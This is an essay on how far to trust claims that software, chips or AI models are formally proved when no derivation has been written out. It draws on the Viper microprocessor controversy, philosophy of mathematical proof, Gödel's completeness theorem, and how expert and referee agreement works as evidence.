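# Trusting claimed formal proofs of software and AI models that were never written out

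## What it means to claim a formal proof that nobody has written

A formal proof, or derivation, is a finite list of formulas in a formal language. Each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule, and the last is the statement that the derivation proves. The rules depend only on the form of the formulas, so a machine can check the list. Most mathematical proofs are informal. They are arguments in prose and symbols, written for expert readers, and they leave out routine steps. In *Formal Proof*, the mathematician Thomas Hales described a "wide gulf" between the two kinds of proof.

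People sometimes call a program, a chip or an AI model formally proved, or provable, when all they have is an informal proof, or less. An unwritten proof is a formal derivation that people say exists, or say they could obtain, but that no person or machine has produced. The claim may still deserve a good deal of belief. How much depends on what it covers and on what connects the formulas in the derivation to the system that someone wants to rely on.

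Sellers have a motive to make such claims. The Viper microprocessor went on sale in the late 1980s. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, had designed it for uses such as civil aviation and the control of nuclear power plants. Promotional material offered a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it", and another advertisement claimed that the proof extended to the logic gates. Avra Cohn, who had done the formal verification at Cambridge, replied in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that, as far as Cohn knew, nobody had formally proved anything at or near gate level. By then, buyers were finding uses for the chip in releasing weapons from tactical aircraft. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) traced the controversy to a basic disagreement about what "proof" means.

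Mathematicians constantly rely on unwritten proofs, though more innocently. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can check every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. AI has added to the results that need checking. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, reports that about 45% came with code for Lean, a program that checks derivations. The other roughly 400 papers had none, and three of those have since been retracted over a sign error.

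People can also call software "proved" when the work done doesn't justify the word. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported in 2026 that an AI model had formalised one of the company's code libraries, mostly in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Some readers concluded that verification now takes only a prompt. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcomed the bug-finding but denied that such a run settles whether the code is correct.

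A false belief about a chip in a reactor's control system can do far more harm than a false theorem, which mostly wastes other mathematicians' time. The people it would harm can seldom inspect the proof themselves.

### One small program

The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, uses a program called Abs, which takes an integer x and returns −x if x is less than zero and x otherwise. An engineer might want to know that the result is never negative. In formal notation, this is "for every integer x, 0 ≤ Abs(x)". That formula is the specification, the formal statement of the property the system is supposed to have.

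A derivation can only be about a mathematical stand-in for the system, called the system description, and not about a file on a disk or currents in a processor. Here the system description needs only two formulas, one for each branch of the program.

The informal proof takes one sentence. If x is negative the program returns −x, which is positive, and otherwise it returns x, which is already at least zero. The formal derivation, in which the arrow means "if … then", needs nine lines and three rules. Replacement lets you swap one side of an equation for the other in another formula when both carry the same condition. The rule of cases lets you draw a conclusion that follows from each of two alternatives when at least one of them must hold. Generalisation lets you put "for every x" in front of a formula proved for an arbitrary x.

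| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x < 0 → Abs(x) = −x | system description, first branch |
| 2 | 0 ≤ x → Abs(x) = x | system description, second branch |
| 3 | x < 0 → 0 ≤ −x | axiom of arithmetic |
| 4 | x < 0 or 0 ≤ x | axiom of arithmetic |
| 5 | 0 ≤ x → 0 ≤ x | axiom of logic |
| 6 | x < 0 → 0 ≤ Abs(x) | replacement, lines 1 and 3 |
| 7 | 0 ≤ x → 0 ≤ Abs(x) | replacement, lines 2 and 5 |
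| 8 | 0 ≤ Abs(x) | cases, lines 4, 6 and 7 |
| 9 | for every integer x, 0 ≤ Abs(x) | generalisation, line 8 |

No mathematician would write out line 5, but line 7 depends on it. Even this list leaves out steps, since a stricter system would derive lines 3 and 4 from more basic facts about the integers. A tester can try a thousand or a million inputs, but the nine lines prove the claim in line 9 for every input.

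Hardly anyone writes out the list of steps in a formal proof by hand. People and AI systems build it in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The user types short commands, and the software searches for the steps and assembles them. Only a small component, the kernel, decides whether the result counts as a proof. Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), put Lean's main kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. Everything outside the kernel can be unreliable, even to the point of guessing, because the kernel rejects a list with a bad step.

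### What "there is a proof" can mean

Viper is a useful case because people use the same sentence for several quite different situations that all occurred on this one chip. Its designers described it at successive levels of detail. The top level gave each instruction's effect on memory and registers. The "major state" level below it broke each instruction into a sequence of events. Next came a "block" level, with units such as the one that does arithmetic, and at the bottom was the circuit of logic gates.

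Nobody had written a formal proof for the gate-level design, though Cohn wrote that someone could in principle verify that level too. One of the designers, C. Pygott, had checked it with an ingenious kind of simulation, which provided some evidence but no argument that a critic could go through line by line.

Another of the designers, W. J. Cullyer, had written an informal prose outline of why the second level, the major-state machine, did what the top level required. Critics can challenge an outline, but each of them has to supply the missing steps and may get them wrong.

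Cohn (1988), in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, took Cullyer's outline and worked through it in HOL, a proof assistant of the time. The proof had twenty-four cases, one for each path an instruction could take. Cohn found minor errors in both of the designers' descriptions, which is some indication of how much a prose outline can miss. HOL ran a small procedure for every inference, and its programming language allowed only those procedures to create theorems. HOL did not save the sequence of steps, so an outsider who wanted to repeat the check had to run the same commands again and trust the same system.

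In the remaining situation, the derivation is written out and checked, which is what most people picture when they hear "proved". Lean, for example, builds an explicit object that represents the whole derivation, and users can export it to a separate checker such as Nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently in a different language. Cohn had wished for something similar, an agreed output format that would let one site mechanically check another's proofs.

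An unwritten proof is also easy to confuse with a written one that outsiders do not see. The owner of a proof may keep it secret. Freer and Subramanian describe zkPi, a system that turns a Lean proof into a cryptographic certificate, so that a stranger can confirm that the proof exists without learning what is in it. Or the proof may be too long for anybody to read. In February 2026 the maintainers of a Lean project on sphere packing in eight dimensions merged an AI-generated contribution of more than 50,000 lines. Cohn's later work on Viper's block level ran to several million elementary inferences, which nobody would have read even if HOL had saved them. Secrecy and length both deprive people of the argument and most of what they might have learned from it, but a written proof can still be checked. Claiming an unwritten proof amounts to predicting what would happen if somebody tried to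 write it, because there is nothing yet to check.

### From the proof to the system

Suppose someone trusts a real system to have some property "because there is a proof". That person has to believe four things:

1. A derivation of the formal statement exists.
2. The logic and the axioms are sound, so that no derivation leads from true axioms to a false statement.
3. The formal statement says what was meant.
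4. The system description matches the real system.

Link 1 requires only that some derivation of the theorem exists. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) calls this the "thin" claim and distinguishes it from the "thick" claim that a derivation exists which follows a particular informal proof. A mathematician who admires an elegant argument may need the thick claim, but an aircraft passenger needs only the thin one. An informal proof supports the thin claim by way of the thesis that experts could, with enough work, turn a correct informal proof into a derivation. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) discusses this thesis as the "Standard View".

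Link 2 tends to worry newcomers more than practitioners. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proof of seL4, an operating-system core with one of the best-known software proofs. It leaves out the assumptions that higher-order logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checks this one proof correctly, because it considers them different in kind. It advises anyone anxious about the proof to worry instead about the listed assumptions on hardware and low-level code, which are much likelier sources of trouble. That ranking seems right, but the link still matters because Lean itself has had a soundness bug, as Xena notes.

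Abs shows the problem at link 3. A program that ignores its input and always returns 0 meets the specification, because its result is never negative, but it is useless as an absolute value. The Dafny guide fixes the specification by also requiring the result to equal x or −x. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warns in *The Proof* that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk and leave it to human readers, since a kernel compares a derivation with a statement and has no access to anyone's intentions. Even a gross mistake can pass. DeDeo and Duede recall an early attempt to formalise a theorem about prime numbers in which the definition of "prime" admitted no primes.

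Link 4 fails for Abs on ordinary computers. The nine lines treat x as a mathematical integer, of which there is no smallest. Java's standard integers occupy 32 bits and run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest value has no positive counterpart, and negating it gives the same negative number back, so line 3 is false for exactly that input. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a proposal for a variant that reports an error instead, describes the behaviour as "surprising, but true". The derivation is still valid for mathematical integers.

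Cohn held that links 3 and 4 can never be proved, because logic cannot reason about an intention or a physical chip. The block-level work illustrated the problem. Cohn had to assemble a formal description from the designers' diagrams and text, swapped two line names by mistake, and derived plausible-looking results from the faulty version. An unsystematic inspection revealed the mistake much later. A broken link removes the reason for confidence that the proof was supposed to give, but the product may still be fine. The errors that Cohn found in Viper's more abstract descriptions did not appear in the manufactured chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from other documents.

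The probability that all four links hold is at least 1 minus the sum of their probabilities of failure, whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of failure is 1% for the derivation, 0.1% for the logic, and 5% each for the statement and the system description. The probability that all four hold is then at least 88.9%. Writing out and checking the derivation would raise this lower bound to at most 89.9%. If the derivation's probability of failure were 30% instead, the same work could raise the bound by up to 30 percentage points.

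Agreement among experts bears mainly on that first doubt. People who read an informal proof ask whether each step would hold up if written out in full, which is close to asking whether a derivation exists. They generally take the logic for granted. They may notice that a statement does not express what was intended, but an unwritten proof often comes without a formal statement to examine, only a phrase such as "the result is never negative", which could be formalized in several different ways. Skill in judging proofs gives them no special authority on the match with the real system. A hundred mathematicians could correctly approve the argument by cases for Abs, and somebody who knows Java would still have to supply the fact about its lowest integer.

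## The argument that an accepted informal proof shows a derivation exists

People who believe in an unwritten derivation usually have an informal proof, and they reason from it like this:

1. The informal proof is correct by the standards of its field.
2. Routine work would expand every step of a correct informal proof into formal steps.
3. Therefore a derivation of the theorem exists.

The conclusion follows from the premises. An informal proof has finitely many steps, and if each expands into a finite list of formulas, the lists joined together make a derivation. Acceptance is not enough for premise 1 to hold, since experts sometimes accept a proof with a hole in it. Most of the philosophical dispute is about premise 2 and about what the conclusion can be used for. Some people use it only as a reason to believe that a derivation exists. Some philosophers have hoped that derivations would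 also explain why mathematicians agree so readily and make so few lasting mistakes.

### Sketches and indicators

The best-known version of this argument comes from the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane. In a 1986 book, he described an ordinary proof as a sketch with enough detail for "a routine translation of this sketch into a formal proof". Hamami (2022), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, uses Mac Lane's 1934 doctoral thesis to show that he had a specific method in mind. In the thesis, Mac Lane listed some twenty to twenty-five moves that recur in proofs, such as substituting a definition or applying an earlier theorem to a special case, and worked out the combination of elementary logical rules behind each one. Anyone can turn a proof built from such moves into a derivation by replacing each move with its combination.

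Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name, spread the same idea through an influential treatise. They called the translation "no more than an exercise of patience", though a very tedious one. Stated exactly, this standard view of rigour holds that a proof is rigorous if and only if a routine translation would turn it into a derivation.

In 2004 the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed the "derivation-indicator view", on which an ordinary proof indicates that a derivation exists in some formal system but isn't an abbreviation of that derivation. He also used the indicated derivations to explain why mathematicians agree about proofs to a degree that is rare among human beings, which he put down to their recognising mechanical procedures of some sort behind the prose.

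Azzouni later gave up the idea that underlying derivations explain why mathematicians agree. A derivation that nobody has written can't cause agreement. The philosopher Brendan Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, quotes Azzouni's admission of 2009 that he kept picturing mathematicians as unknowingly sensitive to "a background of nonexistent formal derivations". Azzouni (2017), in *Does Reason Evolve?*, dates the change of mind to 2005, when he realised that none of his ways of linking informal proofs to derivations would make the derivations accessible enough to explain what mathematicians do. He kept the existence of a derivation as the standard an informal proof has to meet. To explain how people meet it, he turned to "inference packages", bundles of reasoning about a particular topic that a mathematician can apply in one go.

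### What "routine" hides

Hardy and Wright's number theory textbook proves in a few lines that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. If it were, there would be whole numbers a and b with no common factor such that a² = 2b². The book continues, "Hence a² is even, and therefore a is even."

Most readers read the second half of that sentence without stopping to check it. The expanded version first defines an even number as 2k and an odd number as 2k + 1, where k is a whole number.

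| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a² is even | temporary assumption |
| 2 | a is even or a is odd | earlier theorem: every whole number is one or the other |
| 3 | a is odd | temporary assumption |
| 4 | a = 2k + 1 | definition of "odd", line 3, with k as a new name |
| 5 | a² = (2k + 1)² | replacement, line 4 |
| 6 | (2k + 1)² = 2(k(2k + 1) + k) + 1 | laws of arithmetic |
| 7 | a² = 2(k(2k + 1) + k) + 1 | replacement, lines 5 and 6 |
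| 8 | a² is odd | definition of "odd", line 7 |
| 9 | a² is not both even and odd | earlier theorem: no whole number is both |
| 10 | a is not odd | lines 1, 8 and 9 conflict, so cancel line 3 |
| 11 | a is even | lines 2 and 10 |
| 12 | if a² is even, then a is even | line 11, cancelling line 1 |

Many formal systems allow temporary assumptions like lines 1 and 3, as long as a later rule cancels them. The table is still far from a full derivation. Line 6 alone takes seven smaller steps. One writes the square as a product, and the other six each apply a law such as a(b + c) = ab + ac. The earlier theorem behind line 2 needs a proof by induction. A derivation in set theory would first have to define whole numbers, addition and multiplication in terms of sets.

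A student who can't see why the step holds also has to decide how to start proving it, since nothing in the textbook suggests supposing that a is odd. The student therefore has to search for a proof, if only a small one.

Hamami builds this search into an account of what a routine translation would be. It passes through four levels of detail:

- The first level is the proof as printed.
- At the second, every step is one that a trained reader accepts at once. To get there, the reader fills each gap by searching for the missing steps, using methods that are common knowledge in the field and that work in a reasonable time.
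- The third level uses only the axioms and elementary rules that students accept at the start of their training. Mathematicians pick up further rules as they go, such as "from 'X² is even', infer 'X is even'". Each such rule once had a justification in terms of simpler ones. The translation puts the justification back in place of the rule, and repeats this until only the elementary rules remain. The process must end because the training was finite.
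- The last level is a derivation in a formal system such as set theory. Getting there means translating the language and replacing each starting axiom and elementary rule with its formal counterpart, which proof assistants already do for much of undergraduate mathematics.

Hamami uses "routine" to mean that an algorithm could do the work, though it could still be extremely laborious. Software already does it for very simple texts. In *Interpreting Naproche*, Carl and Koepke describe a system that automatically turns simple natural-language proofs into derivations, and they offer it as support for Azzouni's original view.

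The weak point is the account of how mathematicians judge proofs, which Hamami admits is an empirical claim that still needs evidence. He does offer an indirect argument, based on an imagined game in which a challenger may question any step or premise of a proof and the defender must answer from what she already knew when she called the proof rigorous. Hamami says that if she judged it properly, she can answer every challenge down to the elementary rules, and her answers add up to a nearly formal proof.

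The argument depends heavily on the word "properly". Azzouni remarks that readers quite often accept steps on authority, feeling that they are probably right. Such a reader would lose the game within a few moves, as would most mathematicians who cite a big theorem from another field. The defender would have to be a whole community, with each member able to defend a part, and one has to check whether the community has covered every part of a given proof.

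### One wrong step

Jeremy Avigad, who defends the standard view, has pointed out an awkward consequence of it. A list of formulas with one wrong step is not a derivation. Suppose that a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step, independently of the others. The chance of judging all the steps correctly is then about 37% for a hundred steps and under 2% for four hundred. Derivations are much longer than that, and an informal proof gives the reader less information than a derivation would. It is hard to see how reading an informal proof could justify believing that a derivation exists.

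Avigad answers that informal proofs are much sturdier than derivations, an argument Larvor sets out and largely admires. A competent reader who finds a misprint or a misstated lemma can usually see how to repair it, and the repaired proof points to a derivation just as well. Mathematicians also write in ways that keep errors rare and visible. They leave out familiar material so that readers can concentrate on what is new. They state lemmas in general terms, which makes any counterexample easier to find. They also like to reach a result by more than one route. If two independent arguments support a step, and each has a one in twenty chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in four hundred.

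This helps premise 1, because a proof no longer has to be right in every line, as long as somebody could fix it. But Larvor noticed that Avigad's strategies are all about informal proofs and don't involve derivations, so someone who rejected the standard view entirely could adopt all of them. Much of the list would also be good advice for lawyers and historians, so, as Larvor concedes, critics of the standard view still have to explain why mathematics is so much more reliable than law.

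### A route that skips the steps

Hamami obtains the derivation by working through the informal proof. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 can show that a derivation exists without that work. It concerns first-order logic, in which "for every" and "there is" range over individual objects, such as numbers, and not over properties of those objects. A structure is any collection of objects, with operations and relations on them, in which the formulas of a language are true or false. A statement follows from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure in which all the axioms are true. Gödel proved that whenever a statement follows from first-order axioms in this sense, a derivation of it from those axioms exists.

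In any structure where the formulas for the two branches of the absolute-value program, Abs, and the two axioms of arithmetic hold, whether its elements are integers, fractions or anything else, the program's result is never negative. So a derivation had to exist, even if nobody had ever written out its nine lines.

In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel used Gödel's completeness theorem to make precise the ordinary, undefined notion of one statement following from others. If a statement has a derivation from some axioms, it follows from them in the ordinary sense. If it follows in the ordinary sense, it is true in every structure where the axioms are true. And if it is true in all those structures, it has a derivation, by Gödel's theorem. The three notions therefore coincide for first-order statements.

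This greatly helps premise 2. If a conclusion follows from the axioms, a derivation exists, whether the mathematician saw that it follows by applying rules, picturing a surface or thinking about what the words mean. The derivation may look nothing like the informal proof, so this supports only what DeDeo and Duede call the thin claim, that some derivation exists.

However, a statement can be true without following from the axioms. Consider a program that works through every possible derivation from the usual axioms of set theory and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs for ever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that fact can't be derived from them. An engineer could therefore have excellent reasons for believing, correctly, that the program never halts, even though no derivation from those axioms exists. Few commercial programs are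 like this, but anyone who claims an unwritten proof ought to be able to name the axioms.

The theorem also gives no useful limit on the length of a derivation. A machine that lists all derivations in order will eventually reach the right one, but for axioms as rich as those of arithmetic, no computable formula limits the length of a given theorem's shortest derivation. If one did, a machine could decide whether any statement was provable by searching up to that limit, and Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no machine can do that. The theorem in this form also doesn't cover the higher-order logics that many proof assistants use, although people can usually restate the mathematics in first-order set theory.

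### Is the expansion really routine?

Yehuda Rav, a mathematician and the most persistent critic of the standard view, thought that formalising a proof loses what matters in it. He compared proofs to experimental procedures, which scientists study to learn techniques they can reuse. He also held that the steps of a proof depend on the meanings of its terms, which no formal calculus can capture. Weatherall and Wolfson similarly argue that being formalisable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge.

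Rav may well be right about what gets lost when an informal proof is turned into a derivation. Still, a derivation can exist even if nobody would learn anything from reading it, and someone who only wants to know whether a program can return a negative number doesn't need to learn anything else from the proof.

Another of Rav's points does bear on whether a derivation exists. When a reader can't see why B follows from A, he fills the gap with intermediate claims. A student may then ask why the first of those follows, and so on. Rav saw no theoretical reason why the questions should ever reach a step that needs no further support. If they never did, premise 2 would be false. Azzouni asked in reply why a finite piece of reasoning should correspond to anything infinite. Gödel's completeness theorem provides a firmer answer. If B follows from A together with first-order axioms, then a finite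 chain of formal steps derives B from them. So the objection succeeds only if the reader relies on meanings that go beyond the axioms. That can happen, usually because someone has left out an axiom.

Larvor (2011), in *How to think about informal proofs*, questions the word "routine". He observes that mathematicians reason not only from sentence to sentence but also by manipulating diagrams, notation and mental pictures, in ways that work for some subjects and not for others. Hamami replies that a rule limited to one subject is still a rule. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the fact that a number greater than 1 that divides another number can't also divide the next one up. This rule applies only to whole numbers, but it still has a valid expansion.

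Larvor's later paper has a harder example. The problem is to prove that, for any two potatoes, you can draw a closed loop on the skin of one that has exactly the same size and shape as some loop on the skin of the other. The solution, which Larvor credits to the mathematician Tim Gowers, is to imagine that the potatoes can pass through each other and to push one into the other. The line where the two skins cross lies on both potatoes, so it gives the matching loops.

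Most people find this convincing at once. But to write a derivation, somebody has to define what counts as a potato and how smooth its skin must be, and then show how to place the two so that the skins cross in a proper loop and don't just touch at a point. The proof includes none of this. The computer scientist John Alan Robinson, whom Hamami quotes, thought that formalising a proof often "has the feel of a fresh and separate mathematical problem". Hamami answers that a procedure can be hard to carry out and still be algorithmic. That is a fair answer to a complaint about effort, but it works less well for the potatoes, because an algorithm needs a definite input, and here a person has to choose the definitions first.

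Larvor seems right to me on this point, but it weakens the argument less than one might expect. He accepts that there are compelling reasons to think every sound informal proof has a formal counterpart in principle. The argument does have to drop the idea that the text already contains this counterpart and that anyone patient enough could extract it. This matters a good deal for software, because whoever chooses the definitions also chooses what is being proved about the product.

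### Too many derivations, or one too long

*A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs* (Tanswell, 2015) starts from the success of proof assistants, which people usually take as support for the standard view. Two people who formalise the same informal proof may produce quite different derivations. Anyone who holds that an informal proof owes its correctness to a derivation behind it must then explain which derivation that is, and what stops the same text from corresponding to both a correct formal proof and a faulty one.

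Hamami answers that the relevant derivations are those the routine translation would produce, and that a proof which readers have correctly judged to be rigorous can produce only correct ones. The potato example makes the first half of that answer look doubtful, because different choices of definition lead to different derivations and the text doesn't determine which to use. But someone who wants to know only whether a derivation exists needs just one, and having several ways to get there makes it more likely that at least one works. Tanswell's objection is a problem for those who want a particular derivation to explain why the informal proof is correct.

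The computer scientist Andrzej Pelc objects instead that the derivation may be too long for anyone to check. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (Pelc 2014), an extended version of a 2009 paper, is quite favorable to derivations that people actually have. Pelc imagines journals that require a derivation of at most 1,000 steps with every theorem, run it through a public checker, and give the theorem a number that later derivations can cite. A mathematician could then safely use an obscure result without understanding its proof. Pelc disagrees with Rav, who had denied that a checker's approval would add any confidence.

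But most theorems came with no such derivation, and Pelc argued that merely possible ones give no confidence at all. Let L(T) be the number of steps in the shortest derivation of a theorem T from the axioms of set theory. Now take the time left before the universe runs down, and divide it by the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, since nothing observable can happen faster than that. The result, Q, is the most steps that a single device could ever check. No device can be smaller than an elementary particle, so multiply Q by P, the number of such particles in the observable universe:

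M = P × Q

Nobody could ever check a derivation with more than M steps, even by turning the whole universe into a computer. Pelc's example was Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Pelc, nobody had justified any upper limit on L, the length of its shortest derivation, so nobody knew whether L was below M, though Pelc didn't claim that it was above M. Pelc argued that people who draw confidence from a derivation have to show that somebody could in principle check it, and that they hadn't shown this for Fermat's Last Theorem.

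Pelc's argument doesn't challenge the conclusion that a derivation exists, since a derivation with more than M lines is still finite. The worry about length also looks exaggerated to me, at least for ordinary mathematics. Each line of a derivation may use any earlier line, so a theorem needs proving only once, however often later ones rely on it. Suppose, very generously, that a theorem rests on a billion informal steps in the literature, and that each expands into a billion formal ones. The derivation would then have 10¹⁸ steps, far fewer than M, which has well over a hundred digits. This is a rough estimate, not a proof, and it depends on the step-by-step version of the argument, because Gödel's theorem doesn't limit the length of a derivation. If a computer has checked a derivation, we already know it is short enough to check.

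Even so, Pelc is right that confidence in an informally proved theorem doesn't come from a formal derivation. People came to believe Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had written a derivation of it, so their confidence didn't come from one, even if the derivation turns out to be short.

### What is left of the argument

Larvor (2016), in *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians' proofs secure mathematical knowledge*, makes the same point without relying on length. If an informal proof of a theorem C is only a recipe for a derivation, then it first establishes that a derivation of C exists, rather than C itself. But that is also a mathematical claim, so it needs a proof. If that proof is again only a recipe, we have a regress. If the informal proof can establish the claim directly, we might as well say that it establishes C directly.

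Hamami escapes the regress by reversing the order, so that readers first judge the informal proof to be good by ordinary means and then infer that a derivation exists. This seems right, and it gives the argument a limited use. Someone who is 90% sure that an informal proof is correct, and 99% sure that a correct proof of that kind has a derivation, should be at least 89% sure that a derivation exists, even if nobody has written any of it.

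The conclusion that a derivation exists can't be used as further support for the theorem, because all confidence in that conclusion came from the informal proof. It also doesn't explain why mathematicians are reliable. Azzouni himself gave up hope that it would, and Avigad's better explanation doesn't rely on derivations. So when a company says its product is formally provable but has only an informal proof, the word "formally" shouldn't change the confidence a buyer got from the informal proof.

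## How much expert agreement adds

Most people who rely on an informal proof haven't read it. Someone buying a chip has at best the word of people who say they checked the argument, and a mathematician who borrows a theorem from another field is often in the same position. *In the Margins* (Longworth, 2015) opens with a famous example of such testimony. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no cube is the sum of two cubes, that the same is true of all higher powers, and that he had a marvellous proof that was too long to fit in the margin. Fermat was one of the best mathematicians alive, and he was right about the theorem, but most mathematicians now doubt that he had a proof.

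### Relying on people you can't check

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) defends believing things on an expert's word. Suppose A has good reasons to believe something and B doesn't, but B has good reasons to think A does. Hardwig held that B's belief is then rational, even if B couldn't follow A's reasons or see why they are good. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Many of the 99 wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. If B can't know things this way, then none of those physicists knew their own result.

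Hardwig concluded that where experts exist, a layperson should usually defer to them. The layperson can raise an objection, but only the experts can tell whether it's a good one. Hardwig made exceptions for experts who have a stake in the answer, are lying, won't admit a mistake or are covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to outsiders than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument. A buyer who hears about a proof from the seller's own engineers has an obvious reason to consider these suspicions.

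More oddly, Hardwig denied that B's reasons for trusting A are evidence for the claim itself, arguing that the case for a theorem gets no stronger when B finds out that A has a proof. This discovery doesn't strengthen the proof, but it should make B more confident in the theorem if A is more likely to vouch for a true claim than for a false one. Hardwig also argued, more usefully, that a chain of people who each rely on the next has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If a hundred people believe a theorem because they all trust the same referee, a buyer should count their agreement as one opinion.

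### Proofs that an expert can check from the text

A mathematician reading a proof in her own field may not have to trust anyone. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. The expert doesn't need to know who wrote the proof or how they came up with it. The proof can skip steps, as long as experts can fill them in or see that the conclusion follows anyway.

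Easwaran wanted to explain why mathematicians refuse to count some very reliable arguments as proofs. One of these is the Miller–Rabin test, a quick way to find out whether a large number n is prime. It runs a calculation on n together with a smaller number. If n is prime, it always passes. If it isn't, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers will expose it. So if someone picks k smaller numbers at random, the chance that a number which isn't prime passes every time is at most

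(1/4)ᵏ

The Miller–Rabin primality test, run with fifteen random picks, has less than a one in a billion chance of passing a composite number as prime. By contrast, the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, has a proof of around 10,000 pages that almost certainly contains some invalid steps. Mathematicians accept the classification as proved, but they don't accept a run of the test as proof that a number is prime.

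Easwaran's explanation is that readers of the test have to trust its author. If n is composite, as many as a quarter of the numbers below it may fail to reveal this, so a dishonest author could often print a hundred of those and claim to have drawn them at random. No one person has followed the whole classification, but readers can check any page they doubt, so there is no step that everyone has to take on trust.

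Mathematicians rely on testimony for results outside their own fields. Easwaran gives the example of an analyst who hears from set theorists that nobody can prove or refute her claim from the usual axioms. She stops trying, without working through their proof.

Expert agreement is stronger evidence when the informal proof has been published, even if nobody has written out the formal derivation, because each expert could have read the proof and rejected it. If a company says only that its engineers have a convincing argument, outside experts can judge only the engineers, as Fermat's readers had to judge Fermat.

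### When agreement counts as evidence

Experts' approval is evidence that an argument is sound only if they would have been less likely to approve a flawed one. For this to hold, they must have read the proof, not just the announcement, and be competent in that kind of argument, ideally with a record to show it. They must also have been willing to raise objections that outsiders would have heard about. Several approvals are stronger evidence than one only if the experts judged the argument independently.

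An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. A buyer starts out 70% sure that a derivation exists. An expert approves a sound argument with probability 0.95 and a flawed one with probability 0.3. For simplicity, the example treats "the argument is sound" and "a derivation exists" as the same thing, although a derivation can exist when the argument for it has a hole.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The buyer starts with odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Each independent approval multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2. If two of the experts just repeat what the third told them, the buyer should multiply only once.

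The buyer wants to know whether the product itself has the property. Suppose the buyer is also 90% sure that the formal statement expresses the intended property and 90% sure that the system description matches the real system. Suppose too that the buyer takes the logic for granted and treats all these doubts as independent. The last column of the table shows belief in the derivation multiplied by 0.9 twice.

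| What the buyer has heard | Belief that a derivation exists | Belief in the property, based on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from experts | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Three approvals that repeat one reading | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Three independent approvals | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Any number of approvals | at most 1 | at most 0.81 |

Going from one real reading to three raises the buyer's belief that the property holds by about nine percentage points. A thousand more mathematicians could then add only about one more point, because they are all answering a question the buyer has nearly settled.

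The figure of 0.99 also assumes that experts make unrelated mistakes. Easwaran mentions that whole communities of analysts arguably reasoned invalidly in the early nineteenth century. Suppose one flawed argument in ten contains a mistake that everybody in the field would miss, while a single expert still approves 30% of flawed arguments overall. Three approvals then give about 0.95, even if the experts never spoke to each other. The remaining doubt is about 5.2%, roughly four times the 1.3% under full independence. An expert from a different tradition may therefore add more assurance than another from the same school.

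In a paper on when mathematicians rely on results they haven't checked, Andersen and colleagues argue that waiting for several experts to check a proof protects both a mathematician's own work and other people's from its errors. The paper is listed in the Diversity Reading List, a guide to philosophical texts.

### What referees actually check

Journals usually provide fewer readings than that. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and collected 100 technical referee reports. Mathematics journals typically ask only one referee to check a paper's correctness because the work is slow. The interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, though some papers had taken weeks. One interviewee thought that for some papers, perhaps five people in the world could follow all the details.

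Few referees read a proof line by line. Most look for the steps they expect to be difficult and skip parts that seem plausible. One interviewee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent and "simply believed the second part". Reading selectively is often a sensible use of time, since someone who has worked on a problem knows where earlier attempts failed. But it means a favourable report may cover much less than the whole proof.

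How much an expert's agreement adds depends on how the expert checked the proof. Nick Katz listened to Andrew Wiles's lecture course on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without noticing a fundamental flaw. The flaw came to light only later, when Katz was one of the referees and was frequently emailing Wiles questions about the text. Katz was just as competent during the lectures, so it would have been a mistake to count him as an approving expert at that stage.

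Referees also take the author into account. Most mathematics journals tell them who wrote the paper, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees admitted checking papers by well-known authors less closely, at least when those authors were writing in their own specialities. The referee's approval then partly repeats the author's own confidence. Greiffenhagen also summarises a 2014 survey by Mejia-Ramos and Weber, in which 54 mathematicians differed over whether they check every detail and whether they trust certain authors.

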